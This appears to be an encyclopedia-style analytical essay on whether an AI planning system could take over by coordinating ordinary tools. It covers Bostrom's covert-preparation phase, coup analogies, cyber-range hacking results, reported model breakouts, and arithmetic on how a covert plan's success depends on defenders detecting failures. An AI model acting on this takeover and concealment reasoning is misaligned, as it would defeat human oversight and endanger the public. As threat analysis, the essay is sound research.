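# AI takeover by a planning system that coordinates many ordinary weapons and tools

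## What the claim says and where it came from

An AI takeover is an event after which humans as a whole can no longer remove or overrule the AI systems in power, whether or not anyone dies. People have worried about this for at least twenty years, but most of their arguments concern how capable AI might become and what goals it would have, with less attention to the means it would use. Software has no body or army of its own, so anyone who thinks it could win needs to explain what weapons or tools it would use.

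One account of AI takeover holds that the AI would use means that already exist or nearly do, such as hacking, money, drones, persuasion and hired people. None of these could defeat humanity alone. The danger, on this view, comes from a planning system (or AI strategist) that can use many of them together. Such a system chooses goals, decides the order of steps and assigns tasks to other AI systems, machines or people. Newcomers to the debate tend to object that computers have no arms or legs, and the usual replies rely on almost magical technologies such as nanotechnology. People who hold the planner view think such replies are unnecessary. They argue that fairly modest advances in drones, cyberweapons, bioweapons and robots would be enough to kill people in huge numbers.

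The argument makes two claims. The first is that ordinary tools, combined well, provide enough force for a takeover. The second is that planning is what's missing, so a good enough planner could combine them. A reader might accept the first and still doubt that any planner could keep so many parts working together against people who resist. The word "ordinary" is also somewhat questionable, since the list of tools includes bioweapons, and many people in the field think an engineered pathogen could cause a catastrophe without drones or bank accounts.

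The natural comparison is a coup, in which a small group seizes power by using or neutralising the institutions of a state. Coup plotters rarely have more soldiers than the government, but they win if most of the army stays in its barracks. By analogy, AI systems would not have to outfight every military on Earth to take over the world, but they would have to rely on cooperators, people whose work, obedience or silence the takeover depends on, whether or not they know its purpose. Agents would do much of the remaining work. These are AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code environment or a bank account. Collusion means AI systems cooperating against the interests of the people they work for.

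### The older picture: one decisive invention

For a long time, the standard answer to how an AI could take over was that it would invent a new technology. *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, quotes a scenario of this kind by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known writer on extinction by AI. In it, a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work) works out how to build machines on the scale of molecules. It gets outsiders to make a crude first version, which builds a better one, and so on, until the AI controls a manufacturing technology that nobody else has.

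The AI in this story already uses ordinary tools. It buys commercial services over the internet and finds a person it can pay, blackmail or fool into helping. But it uses them only to produce the invention, which it then uses to take over.

A takeover scenario that depends on one overwhelming invention is easy to reject for anyone who thinks the invention is impossible, or that no mind could design it without years of laboratory trial and error. The planner version avoids this objection because nobody disputes that hacking, bribery and drones work. But a campaign with many tools needs far more helpers and time than an overwhelming invention does once it exists, and it can fail wherever an agent departs from the plan or a bank clerk gets suspicious.

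The single-weapon picture is still common. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a policy paper about competition between states over AI, describes military dominance through "superweapons" such as advanced drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse, decisive cyberweapons, or things nobody has imagined yet. When reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) privately asked AI leaders what worried them most, almost all named a pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly to stop. The leaders had in mind a human attacker with AI help, which is a different danger from an AI that ends up in charge.

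### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

The planner claim descends from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group that worked through the book, sets out six of them:

- intelligence amplification, with which a system improves itself
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
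- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for everything else

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. Yudkowsky's scenario depends almost entirely on technology research. The planner claim depends mainly on strategizing instead, and requires only that the other abilities work. It is much less clear how good the strategizing would have to be, and a lot depends on the answer.

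Bostrom also divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI" that gradually gets better at improving itself. In the second, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities increase rapidly in an intelligence explosion. In the third, covert preparation, the AI forms a robust long-term plan, hides its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down, and escapes their control if it needs to. In the fourth, overt implementation, the AI is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it pursues its goals openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove the opposition.

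The claim depends on the step from the third phase to the fourth, when the AI stops hiding. To do that safely, it would need something like what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the invention supplies that lead all at once. A planner with ordinary tools would have to build it up gradually, and it is not obvious that it could finish before someone noticed. One response is that the planner could take more time. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that an entity that does not age could prefer restraint, and could plan over periods so long that humans barely think of them as planning horizons.

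Bostrom did not commit to any particular set of tools. He thought one could foresee the general outcome without knowing the detailed means, as long as the superintelligence had no intellectual peers and humans had arranged no effective safety measures. In *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, written for the Australian Human Rights Institute, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, calls this style of argument an "annoying catch-22". He objects that only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, so nobody can check the prediction. The planner claim has the advantage of being easier to check, because it specifies tools that people can examine.

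Critics also dispute the inference from intelligence to power. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (quoted in [8]), the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a much larger growth in brain size came before humans appeared, and it brought no spectacular gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to a man as a man compares to a mouse, but Davis asks what follows if the right comparison is an elephant and a mouse. Walsh makes a similar point about Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI turns all matter into paperclips. He notes that covering the planet with paperclip factories would require planning permission and would meet lawsuits and activists blocking the bulldozers.

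This objection works better against a machine that relies on cleverness alone than against a planning system. A planner would treat the permits and the protesters as part of the problem, and would spend money on lawyers and publicity, much as large companies do now. But Walsh's point still partly holds, because friction causes delays and anyone whose signature the plan requires might refuse to sign.

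### Amodei's "virtual Bismarck"

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. He asks readers to picture the strategist as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with perhaps 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman and thinking ten times as fast as we do. He then asks what a national security adviser should fear from such a country.

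One fear is that the country of AI systems acts on its own behalf. Amodei thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by military means or through influence and control. It could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, research on physical technologies, relationship building and statecraft. He answers the objection that AI systems lack bodies by saying that they could commandeer existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build robots. He also doubts that effective control needs a physical presence, since people do plenty of work for others they have never met.

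Amodei also fears that the AIs will obey a dictator or a rogue company. He lists four instruments that AI could give a would-be autocrat: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic decision-making. He calls the last a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany through diplomacy and a few short wars. It differs from the other three because it "could optimize the three strategies above for seizing power" and probably think of others. This is very nearly the planner claim, with the large difference that Amodei's Bismarck serves a human ruler.

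*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, makes the same distinction. It uses "AI takeover" to mean that misaligned advanced AI (AI pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend) overpowers humanity, and "human takeover" to mean that whoever controls superintelligence seizes power. A president who plans a coup already has offices, soldiers and some legal authority, and could also use AI for strategic advice, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests. A misaligned AI would start without offices, soldiers or legal authority, and would have to hide from its developers as well as everyone else.

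*AI as Strategist*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, imagines rival governments whose AI agents judge each other's intentions at machine speed, while leaders are often afraid to step in and take back control. RAND also suggests that leaders may be too arrogant, and too unsure of the outcome, to hand over strategy completely when they could take advice and keep the decision. But keeping the decision may mean little if leaders never dare to go against the advice. Mowshowitz argues that humans who nominally have control but cannot exercise it in practice have lost it. By that standard, a virtual Bismarck could end up in power without rebelling.

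### Loss of control, mass death and extinction

People who discuss AI "doom" often confuse loss of control, mass death and extinction. A takeover results in loss of control, meaning that people can no longer remove or overrule the systems in power, though everyone may still be alive. Mass death can happen with humans fully in charge, for instance if terrorists release a pathogen. Extinction means that no humans are left.

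Careful writers distinguish losing control of AI from human extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that in that case "most people could die". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the remark in a story about extinction, but Christiano expects only the loss of control. He describes the deaths as a possibility, and refers to most people rather than everyone.

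*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, another LessWrong essay, also describes AI taking control before any killing. In its story, AI comes to run a fully automated economy and subverts the systems that human experts use to see what is going on. Their screens show false information, as technicians' screens did at Iran's Natanz nuclear site during the attack by the Stuxnet computer worm. The essay describes humanity as already disempowered at that point and treats killing people as a separate matter, for which the AI would have many methods.

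Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares do not find much comfort in the distinction between takeover and extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for their book, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone", because an AI pursuing some goal would consume the Earth for resources. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND who proposed a research project on this question, was more sceptical in Scientific American in 2025, arguing that extinction is harder to bring about than takeover stories suggest. The two positions are partly compatible, because Vermeer's point applies mainly to an AI that has to kill everyone in order to win, and one that had already won could take its time. The right test for the planner claim is therefore loss of control, which is a lower bar than extinction.

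### Why an AI might try

The usual argument about motive is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that learns to pursue many different goals may also learn to seek power. Amodei thinks people mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for a proof. In his experience, AI models pick up a range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from, rather than single-mindedly pursuing one narrow aim. He still worries, because models behave strangely for many reasons, and some of that behaviour could be persistent and destructive. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* adds a condition about time. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from taking over the world if that would take longer. A takeover using many ordinary tools would presumably take months or years, so the planner would have to care about consequences that far ahead.

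The question here is whether an attempt could succeed, which is separate from whether AI systems would make one. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, also separates the two. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, he supposes that "for some weird reason" humans keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow them, and then asks who would win. His argument rests largely on how many copies of the AI there would be.

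### The debate of September 2026

This was a specialist subject until September 2026. Early that month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

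The public was already nervous after OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes the political reaction. Senator Bernie Sanders called for an agreement with China to ban superintelligence, and two members of the House, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a Kill Switch Act that would require the biggest AI firms to be able to disable their systems quickly. President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax".

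Some people inside the industry were dismissive too. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments are "sci-fi" and help the labs recruit. The same story, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), reports that Coxon admitted he needs to work on explaining how AI would end humanity and that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". His resignation post mentions systems that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", but the claim still needs an argument for how these abilities would together lead to humanity's defeat.

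Experts' estimates of the danger differ so much that they are hard to use. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several guesses at p(doom), insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who founded AMI Labs, says doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Elon Musk says around 20%, and Amodei says 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize, gives 10% to 20% but says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

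These people are also guessing at different events. Hubinger and Hinton give odds of extinction, while Axios quotes Amodei's 25% as the chance that things go "really, really badly". Some others count the collapse of civilization or a loss of control.

Surveys help only a little in assessing this claim. MIT Sloan describes a study that asked 272 experts about a range of AI risks, including misuse, misalignment and the centralisation of power. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts put the chances of the worst harms above 10% even if people take some measures against them. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, a panel of five answered no by three to two.

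The 2026 International AI Safety Report was fairly definite that the AI systems of its time could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios lists what systems would first need to get much better at, beginning with long-term autonomous planning. The other abilities are hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

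## Single weapons and weapons used in combination

How much a combination of tools could do depends partly on how much each tool could do alone. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines three of the most feared threats. It considers only whether they could cause extinction, which excludes a collapse of civilization with survivors.

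### RAND's three threats

The team (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would have refuted it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they expected the hypothesis to hold because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone and left aside whether it would try.

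Vermeer and his colleagues asked how an AI might use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill everyone, taking each in turn. Vermeer describes the work as an analysis on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which reprints several passages of the report, calls it a wargame. He and his colleagues had little faith in numerical forecasts of extinction as a guide to policy.

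For nuclear weapons, the report "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints". The main reason, Vermeer writes, is that the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

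The team also considered how AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI a part in launch decisions. An AI could deceive the people who hold launch authority, with propaganda or false technical signals. Or it could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems. Any of these routes could lead to disaster without causing extinction, and they matter more to takeover risk than whether humanity would survive the war.

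The finding on pathogens is less reassuring. Vermeer and his coauthors could not decide whether a pathogen was a likely route to extinction, and write that "we cannot rule out the possibility". In his article, Vermeer goes a little further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the species. The biggest obstacle he sees is that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so something would have to find them. An AI would need people or very capable robots for that, at a time when the people who maintain its computers were dying.

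Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. The report says this case "does present a true extinction threat", but that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental", since somebody would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide their purpose from international monitors.

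In all three cases the authors thought extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and very hard even then. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems, meaning machinery that computers control
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
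- the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it, and to avoid detection

Vermeer says the project would fail if any of the four were missing. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that had them all, perhaps without meaning to.

This list is useful, but it changes a lot when the goal is takeover. The first item becomes easier to meet because an AI would not need to want anyone dead. Any aim that made control worth having would be enough. The third item mostly no longer applies, because people who are still alive can keep the power stations running.

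The same change weakens a popular sceptical argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks disputes about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes one speaker's argument that AI cannot cause extinction while it depends on human infrastructure, because if civilization collapsed, the AI would fail too and some people would outlive it. That seems right for an AI that kills the electricians it depends on. An AI that seized power in something like a coup would have reason to keep them alive and working, though it would still need their cooperation, which they could refuse.

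### What RAND left out

The RAND report assesses each threat separately but acknowledges that this is artificial. Realistically, it says, a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together", which could matter for two reasons. One weapon could kill people who had survived another, so a pathogen would not have to be more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes followed it. And a small population left after society collapsed would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But the report discusses combinations only as a qualification to its three cases and does not analyze them fully.

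A second weapon would kill a smaller share of the first weapon's survivors than it would have killed of the original population, because many of the same people would survive either weapon. Someone on a remote island, for example, is hard to infect and also an unlikely target for a missile. Suppose two weapons would each kill 99 percent of people. If surviving one had no bearing on surviving the other, only 1 percent of 1 percent would live through both, or about 800,000 out of 8 billion. Because the survivors overlap, the actual number would be higher.

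Still, judging the parts separately can miss what they do together. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) analyzed a model of five AI agents by hand and found that no agent could defeat a lawful stop order alone, but 10 of the 31 possible coalitions could.

A few months later, Vermeer and Lathrop moved some way towards combined attacks in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers what could happen if a hostile state or a misaligned AI took control of large numbers of ordinary machines, such as cars, delivery drones and household robots. In a coordinated attack on infrastructure, some machines do damage while others delay the response. The worst result discussed is catastrophic damage to the United States, well short of extinction. This scenario is closer to the planner claim than anything in the three separate cases, because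 none of the machines is much of a weapon on its own.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group that works on extinction risk, also objected to the choice of threats. It pointed out that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to nuclear war, disease and climate change. That's a fair complaint about Vermeer's broader conclusion that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, since the difficulty of three routes is weak evidence that a fourth would be hard. But the complaint is subject to Walsh's catch-22, and RAND chose the three threats people worry about most.

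### Rotterdam, 1940

The Observatory's main objection was that RAND had asked the wrong question, because people who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and disable enough of the opposition, that the rest give up.

The Observatory's example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about one in 7,800 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. If a takeover needs only that many deaths, RAND's calculations about who survives a nuclear winter are irrelevant.

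The number is a little low because it leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five days of fighting, as well as civilians who died elsewhere. Including them brings the share to around 0.05 percent, which doesn't weaken the argument.

The effect of the Rotterdam bombing is hard to separate from the other conditions that helped Germany take over the Netherlands. Germany had invaded four days earlier, and its troops already held the southern part of Rotterdam. The Dutch army was losing, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht too. When the Dutch commander surrendered, a German army was already in the country to accept the surrender. The queen and the cabinet had left for London, but the senior officials of the ministries stayed and kept the administration running under a German commissioner. The occupiers therefore took over a working state with its police, tax offices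 and population registers.

German bombing alone did not make Britain surrender. Between September 1940 and May 1941, air raids killed more than 40,000 British civilians in a population of about 47 million, around seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in the bombing of Rotterdam. But no German soldiers had crossed the Channel, and the British government still had the means to fight.

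Japan is a better case for the Observatory, since it surrendered in 1945 before any army had landed on its main islands. But by then it had lost its navy, it was under blockade, and the Soviet Union had just attacked its forces in Manchuria. Its government also survived to order the surrender, and its soldiers obeyed.

The Observatory is right that control can be achieved with far fewer deaths than extinction, and this is a serious problem for anyone who cites RAND as evidence against takeover. But Rotterdam doesn't show that control takes few resources. The deaths were few because Germany had already invaded and because thousands of Dutch officials went on doing their jobs. An AI would need a substitute for the soldiers on the ground, and it would need people to believe that it could keep hurting them and would stop if they obeyed. Governments today might also try to switch off the AI's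 computers, whereas the Dutch government in 1940 had no comparable way to stop the Luftwaffe.

The example fits the coup analogy quite well. It suggests that the hard part of a takeover is acquiring a working administration, and that killing people contributes only indirectly to that.

### What each tool can do now

Hacking has changed the most since RAND published its report. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's newest models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest such test it had built. Designers of these "cyber ranges" usually plant a weakness for the attacker to find. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no planted attack route and that its builders had reviewed its design for security.

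Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into a network on all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute put the median cost at $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Progress has been very fast, since no model had beaten the institute's smaller and weaker test network until April.

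The test favored the attacker in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The AI Security Institute had already noted that its ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off an alert. That last point would matter more than almost anything else for a planning system that had to stay hidden. The model got in on all twelve attempts, but the test did not measure how often someone would have noticed.

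Other tests are less lopsided. The security company Irregular gives models tasks on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's previous model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and, oddly, 39 percent of the hard ones. It solved none in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent on the first three levels. Irregular also tests complete attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover when something goes wrong. The average success rate on that test rose from 27 percent to 59 percent between the two models.

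Criminals are already using AI agents, though with less sophistication. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and organisations that neglect the basics had less room for error. The agency was more urgent a week later, when it responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It said organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

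Cheap attacks matter to the claim about a planning system because they allow many attempts. At $168 per attempt, money would hardly limit how many networks an AI could attack. The limit would be the risk that one attempt exposes the whole plan.

The AI Security Institute tested more than 30 leading models for its first trends report. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, and all of them were vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

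Answering expert questions is different from doing laboratory work, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some of the best evidence available, because the trial measured practical work directly. It supports the sceptics in *Why They Disagree*, one of whom argues that developing a biological weapon takes real-world expertise that AI can't supply.

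The trial has two limits as evidence about takeover. It used models from mid-2025, which are very old by December 2026. It also tested whether AI can turn a beginner into a competent technician, but a planning system with money might look for people who were already competent. The obstacle would then be that they might refuse to help or realize what they were helping with.

The same sceptic observes that even capable states and groups avoid biological weapons, partly because they cannot protect themselves from their own disease. An AI cannot catch a disease, so this reason would apply to it less strongly, and only for as long as it relied on people who can.

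Nuclear weapons have no publicly known equivalent of a cyber range, so there is little new evidence about them. RAND found that they would leave survivors, but that is almost no evidence about their use for coercion, where the threat matters more than the explosion. Existing arsenals are also an obstacle for the planner, because several governments own weapons that could destroy data centres and power stations. An AI that wanted to rule would have to make sure that none of these weapons were used.

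Cheap drones, unlike engineered diseases, have a long combat record. Both armies in Ukraine use them in enormous numbers, and each side keeps adapting to the other. For example, jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and one response is to let the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several air bases. The agency said the operation took about a year and a half to prepare.

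That operation is probably the closest example in recent warfare to what the planner claim describes. The drones were cheap and fairly ordinary, and the operation succeeded mostly through planning, smuggling and secrecy. But a state at war carried it out, using its own factories, officers and intelligence network. It damaged part of Russia's bomber fleet and did not change who governed Russia. Drones can destroy things and kill people efficiently, but they can't collect taxes or give orders to a ministry, and the robots now on sale mostly can't either.

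### The arithmetic of combination

None of these tools looks sufficient alone. Whether several together would be sufficient depends on how the plan combines them. Each additional step that has to work makes the plan less likely to succeed, while each alternative method for the same step makes it more likely to succeed. People who find it frightening that a planner might take over this way tend to think about the alternative methods, and people who find the idea silly tend to think about the number of steps.

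Suppose a takeover requires three steps, and the planner has one method for each. Each method has a 50 percent chance of working, a number chosen for illustration because nobody knows the real ones. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent.

If the planner has three independent methods for each step, each with a 50 percent chance of working, and tries them all at once, a step fails only when all three methods fail. That happens 12.5 percent of the time, so each step succeeds 87.5 percent of the time. All three steps succeed with probability 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.875, or 67 percent. In general, with *s* steps, *n* methods per step and a chance *p* that each method works, the plan succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)ˢ.

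The planner claim is strong because a plan can go from unlikely to likely to succeed even though each method in it still fails half the time.

But failures get noticed. Suppose each failed try has a 10 percent chance of exposing the plan, and exposure ends it. Each try then has a 5 percent chance of failing and exposing the plan, so the chance of getting through a step's three tries without exposure is 0.95 cubed, or 85.7 percent. Subtracting the 9.1 percent chance that all three methods fail without exposing the plan leaves a 76.6 percent chance of success per step, and 45 percent for the whole plan.

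If each failure has a 50 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance of success drops to 6.7 percent. This is lower than the 12.5 percent for the plan with only one method per step. The risk of exposure does not affect that plan's chance of success, because any single failure already ruins it.

| Methods per step | No exposure | 10% per failure | 25% per failure | 50% per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
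| One | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Two | 42.2% | 34.3% | 24.4% | 12.5% |
| Three | 67.0% | 45.0% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

With three methods, the advantage over the simple plan disappears once the risk reaches about 38 percent per failure. Even at 25 percent, the third method does slightly more harm than good. So the case for using many tools at once depends heavily on how well the defenders notice failed attempts, which the Zero Energy test couldn't measure because it had no defenders.

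The planner's chance of success is lowest when it tries every method at once. It could instead try one method at a time and move to the next only if the last one failed, which would mean fewer attempts and fewer failures. Under the same assumptions, this raises the chance of success to 56 percent when each failure carries a 10 percent risk of exposure, and to 28 percent when each carries a 50 percent risk. However, a slower plan gives people more time to discover it for some other reason and gives defenders more time to improve.

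The example also overstates the planner's chances by assuming that nobody notices successful attempts. Some successes, such as a quiet theft of data, would go unnoticed, but people would notice an attack on a power grid or the takeover of a ministry. If every attempt had a 10 percent chance of exposing the plan, whether it worked or not, the plan with three methods per step would succeed 26 percent of the time and the simple plan 9 percent. Exposure would stop mattering only once the AI was strong enough to act openly, in the last of Bostrom's four phases.

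Three steps is probably too few as well. With ten steps, three methods for each and no risk of exposure, the plan works 26 percent of the time. A 10 percent risk of exposure with each failure lowers that to 7 percent. A sceptic could easily list ten things that have to go right, though a believer would reply that a good planner looks for a plan with fewer steps.

### When failures come together

All these figures assume that each method succeeds or fails independently. In practice, several methods can fail for the same reason, and then having three of them helps much less than it appears to.

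If the three methods for each step always succeed or fail together, the planner effectively has one method per step, and the plan's chance of success falls from 67 percent back to 12.5 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance at each step that the three methods succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the plan succeeds 32 percent of the time, assuming no risk of exposure.

Vermeer and colleagues, for example, worry that an attacker could use one flaw common to many robots to take control of a huge number of them at once. Those robots would provide a lot of force, but they would count as a single method in this arithmetic, because the attacker would lose all of them if the manufacturer found and fixed the flaw in time.

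Defenders can also cause methods that have nothing technical in common to fail together. A bank that discovers a strange fraud may warn other banks and the police, and a government that finds an AI system inside one ministry will presumably search the rest. As in a human conspiracy, the first failure then lowers the chance that the remaining methods work, even if it doesn't expose the whole plan.

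So far correlation has only hurt the planner, but correlation between steps helps it. If all three steps of the simple plan, with one method each, depend on the same unknown fact, they succeed or fail together. Only that one fact has to be favorable, so the plan's chance of success is 50 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the steps are independent.

The planner's capability is the factor most likely to make the steps of a plan, and its backup methods, succeed or fail together. An AI that could outwit one well-run security team could probably outwit several, and one that couldn't would probably fail early. Multiplying a long series of moderate probabilities as if the steps were independent therefore tends to underestimate the plan's chance of success, while treating backup methods as independent overestimates it.

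## What the planning system would have to work out

The planner's ability, which Bostrom calls strategizing, covers several jobs, and a system could be excellent at some and poor at others. The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 illustrates most of these jobs. The plotters included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country, but they lost in three days.

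### The parts of the job

The planning system would have to work out what everyone who could stop the takeover can see, what they want and how they will behave once they feel threatened. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup attempt expected President Mikhail Gorbachev to approve a state of emergency or stand aside, but he refused. The main evidence for such predictions is how people have behaved in the past, which is least reliable when the situation is unprecedented.

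Control of the world is too distant to aim at directly, so the planner also needs intermediate goals, such as money, computers or influence over a ministry, and has to know which of them would bring it closer to control. If it pursues whatever is easiest to count, it may gain less control than it expects. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup sent tanks into Moscow, but some of the crews joined their opponents.

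To put the steps in order, a planner must know which ones depend on others, how long each takes and what each would reveal to opponents. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup announced a state of emergency before arresting Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, although KGB troops were near his country house. He drove to the parliament building and led the resistance from there.

Assigning tasks requires knowing what each helper can do and will agree to do. When the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup wanted to storm the Russian parliament, officers of the KGB's special forces refused. A planning system might expect fewer refusals from copies of itself. But it would still have to describe each task well enough for an agent that sees only a small part of the plan to carry it out, and investigators could find those descriptions.

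A planner also needs spare money, computers and people for when something fails. How much it needs depends on how wrong the plan is likely to be, which is hard to judge in advance. Holding these back slows the rest of the plan, and a covert planner also has to hide them.

The planner has to revise its plan after a surprise. When the 1991 Soviet coup stalled, for example, several plotters flew to Crimea to see Gorbachev, whom they had detained there. To revise well, the planner needs prompt, honest reports and has to tell bad luck from a bad plan. This would be harder for a covert AI than for a government, because the AI couldn't openly ask why something went wrong, and its hired helpers might not know or might lie.

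Computers have helped with ordering tasks and assigning resources for decades, and airlines rely on them for both. More memory and speed would help an AI there, and probably with revising the plan. The extra memory and speed would help less with predicting what a frightened government will do, because much of the necessary information doesn't exist until the government is frightened.

### A thousand plans at once

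Large groups of people can only follow a fairly simple plan. An army staff has to explain its idea to thousands of officers, so it settles on one main effort and mostly sticks to it. Some people who write about AI risk think a planning system would work more like a chess program, which can seem to switch attacks from move to move, while human players tend to pick a strategy and pursue it. An AI with far more working memory than any person might run a thousand plans at once. It could have a separate plan for each country, and for each party, company or ministry within it. It would then drop the plans that failed and put more effort into the ones that worked.

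This would give the system the alternative methods that make a plan with many steps likely to succeed, and defenders who broke up one plot might learn little about the others.

But running a thousand plans also gives the system a thousand chances to get caught. If each plan has a 1 percent chance of exposing the whole scheme, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1 percent each, it is about 37 percent. These figures assume that discovering one plan exposes the rest, which keeping the plans well separated could prevent. However, the plans would share an author and probably computers and money, so one discovery could easily lead to others.

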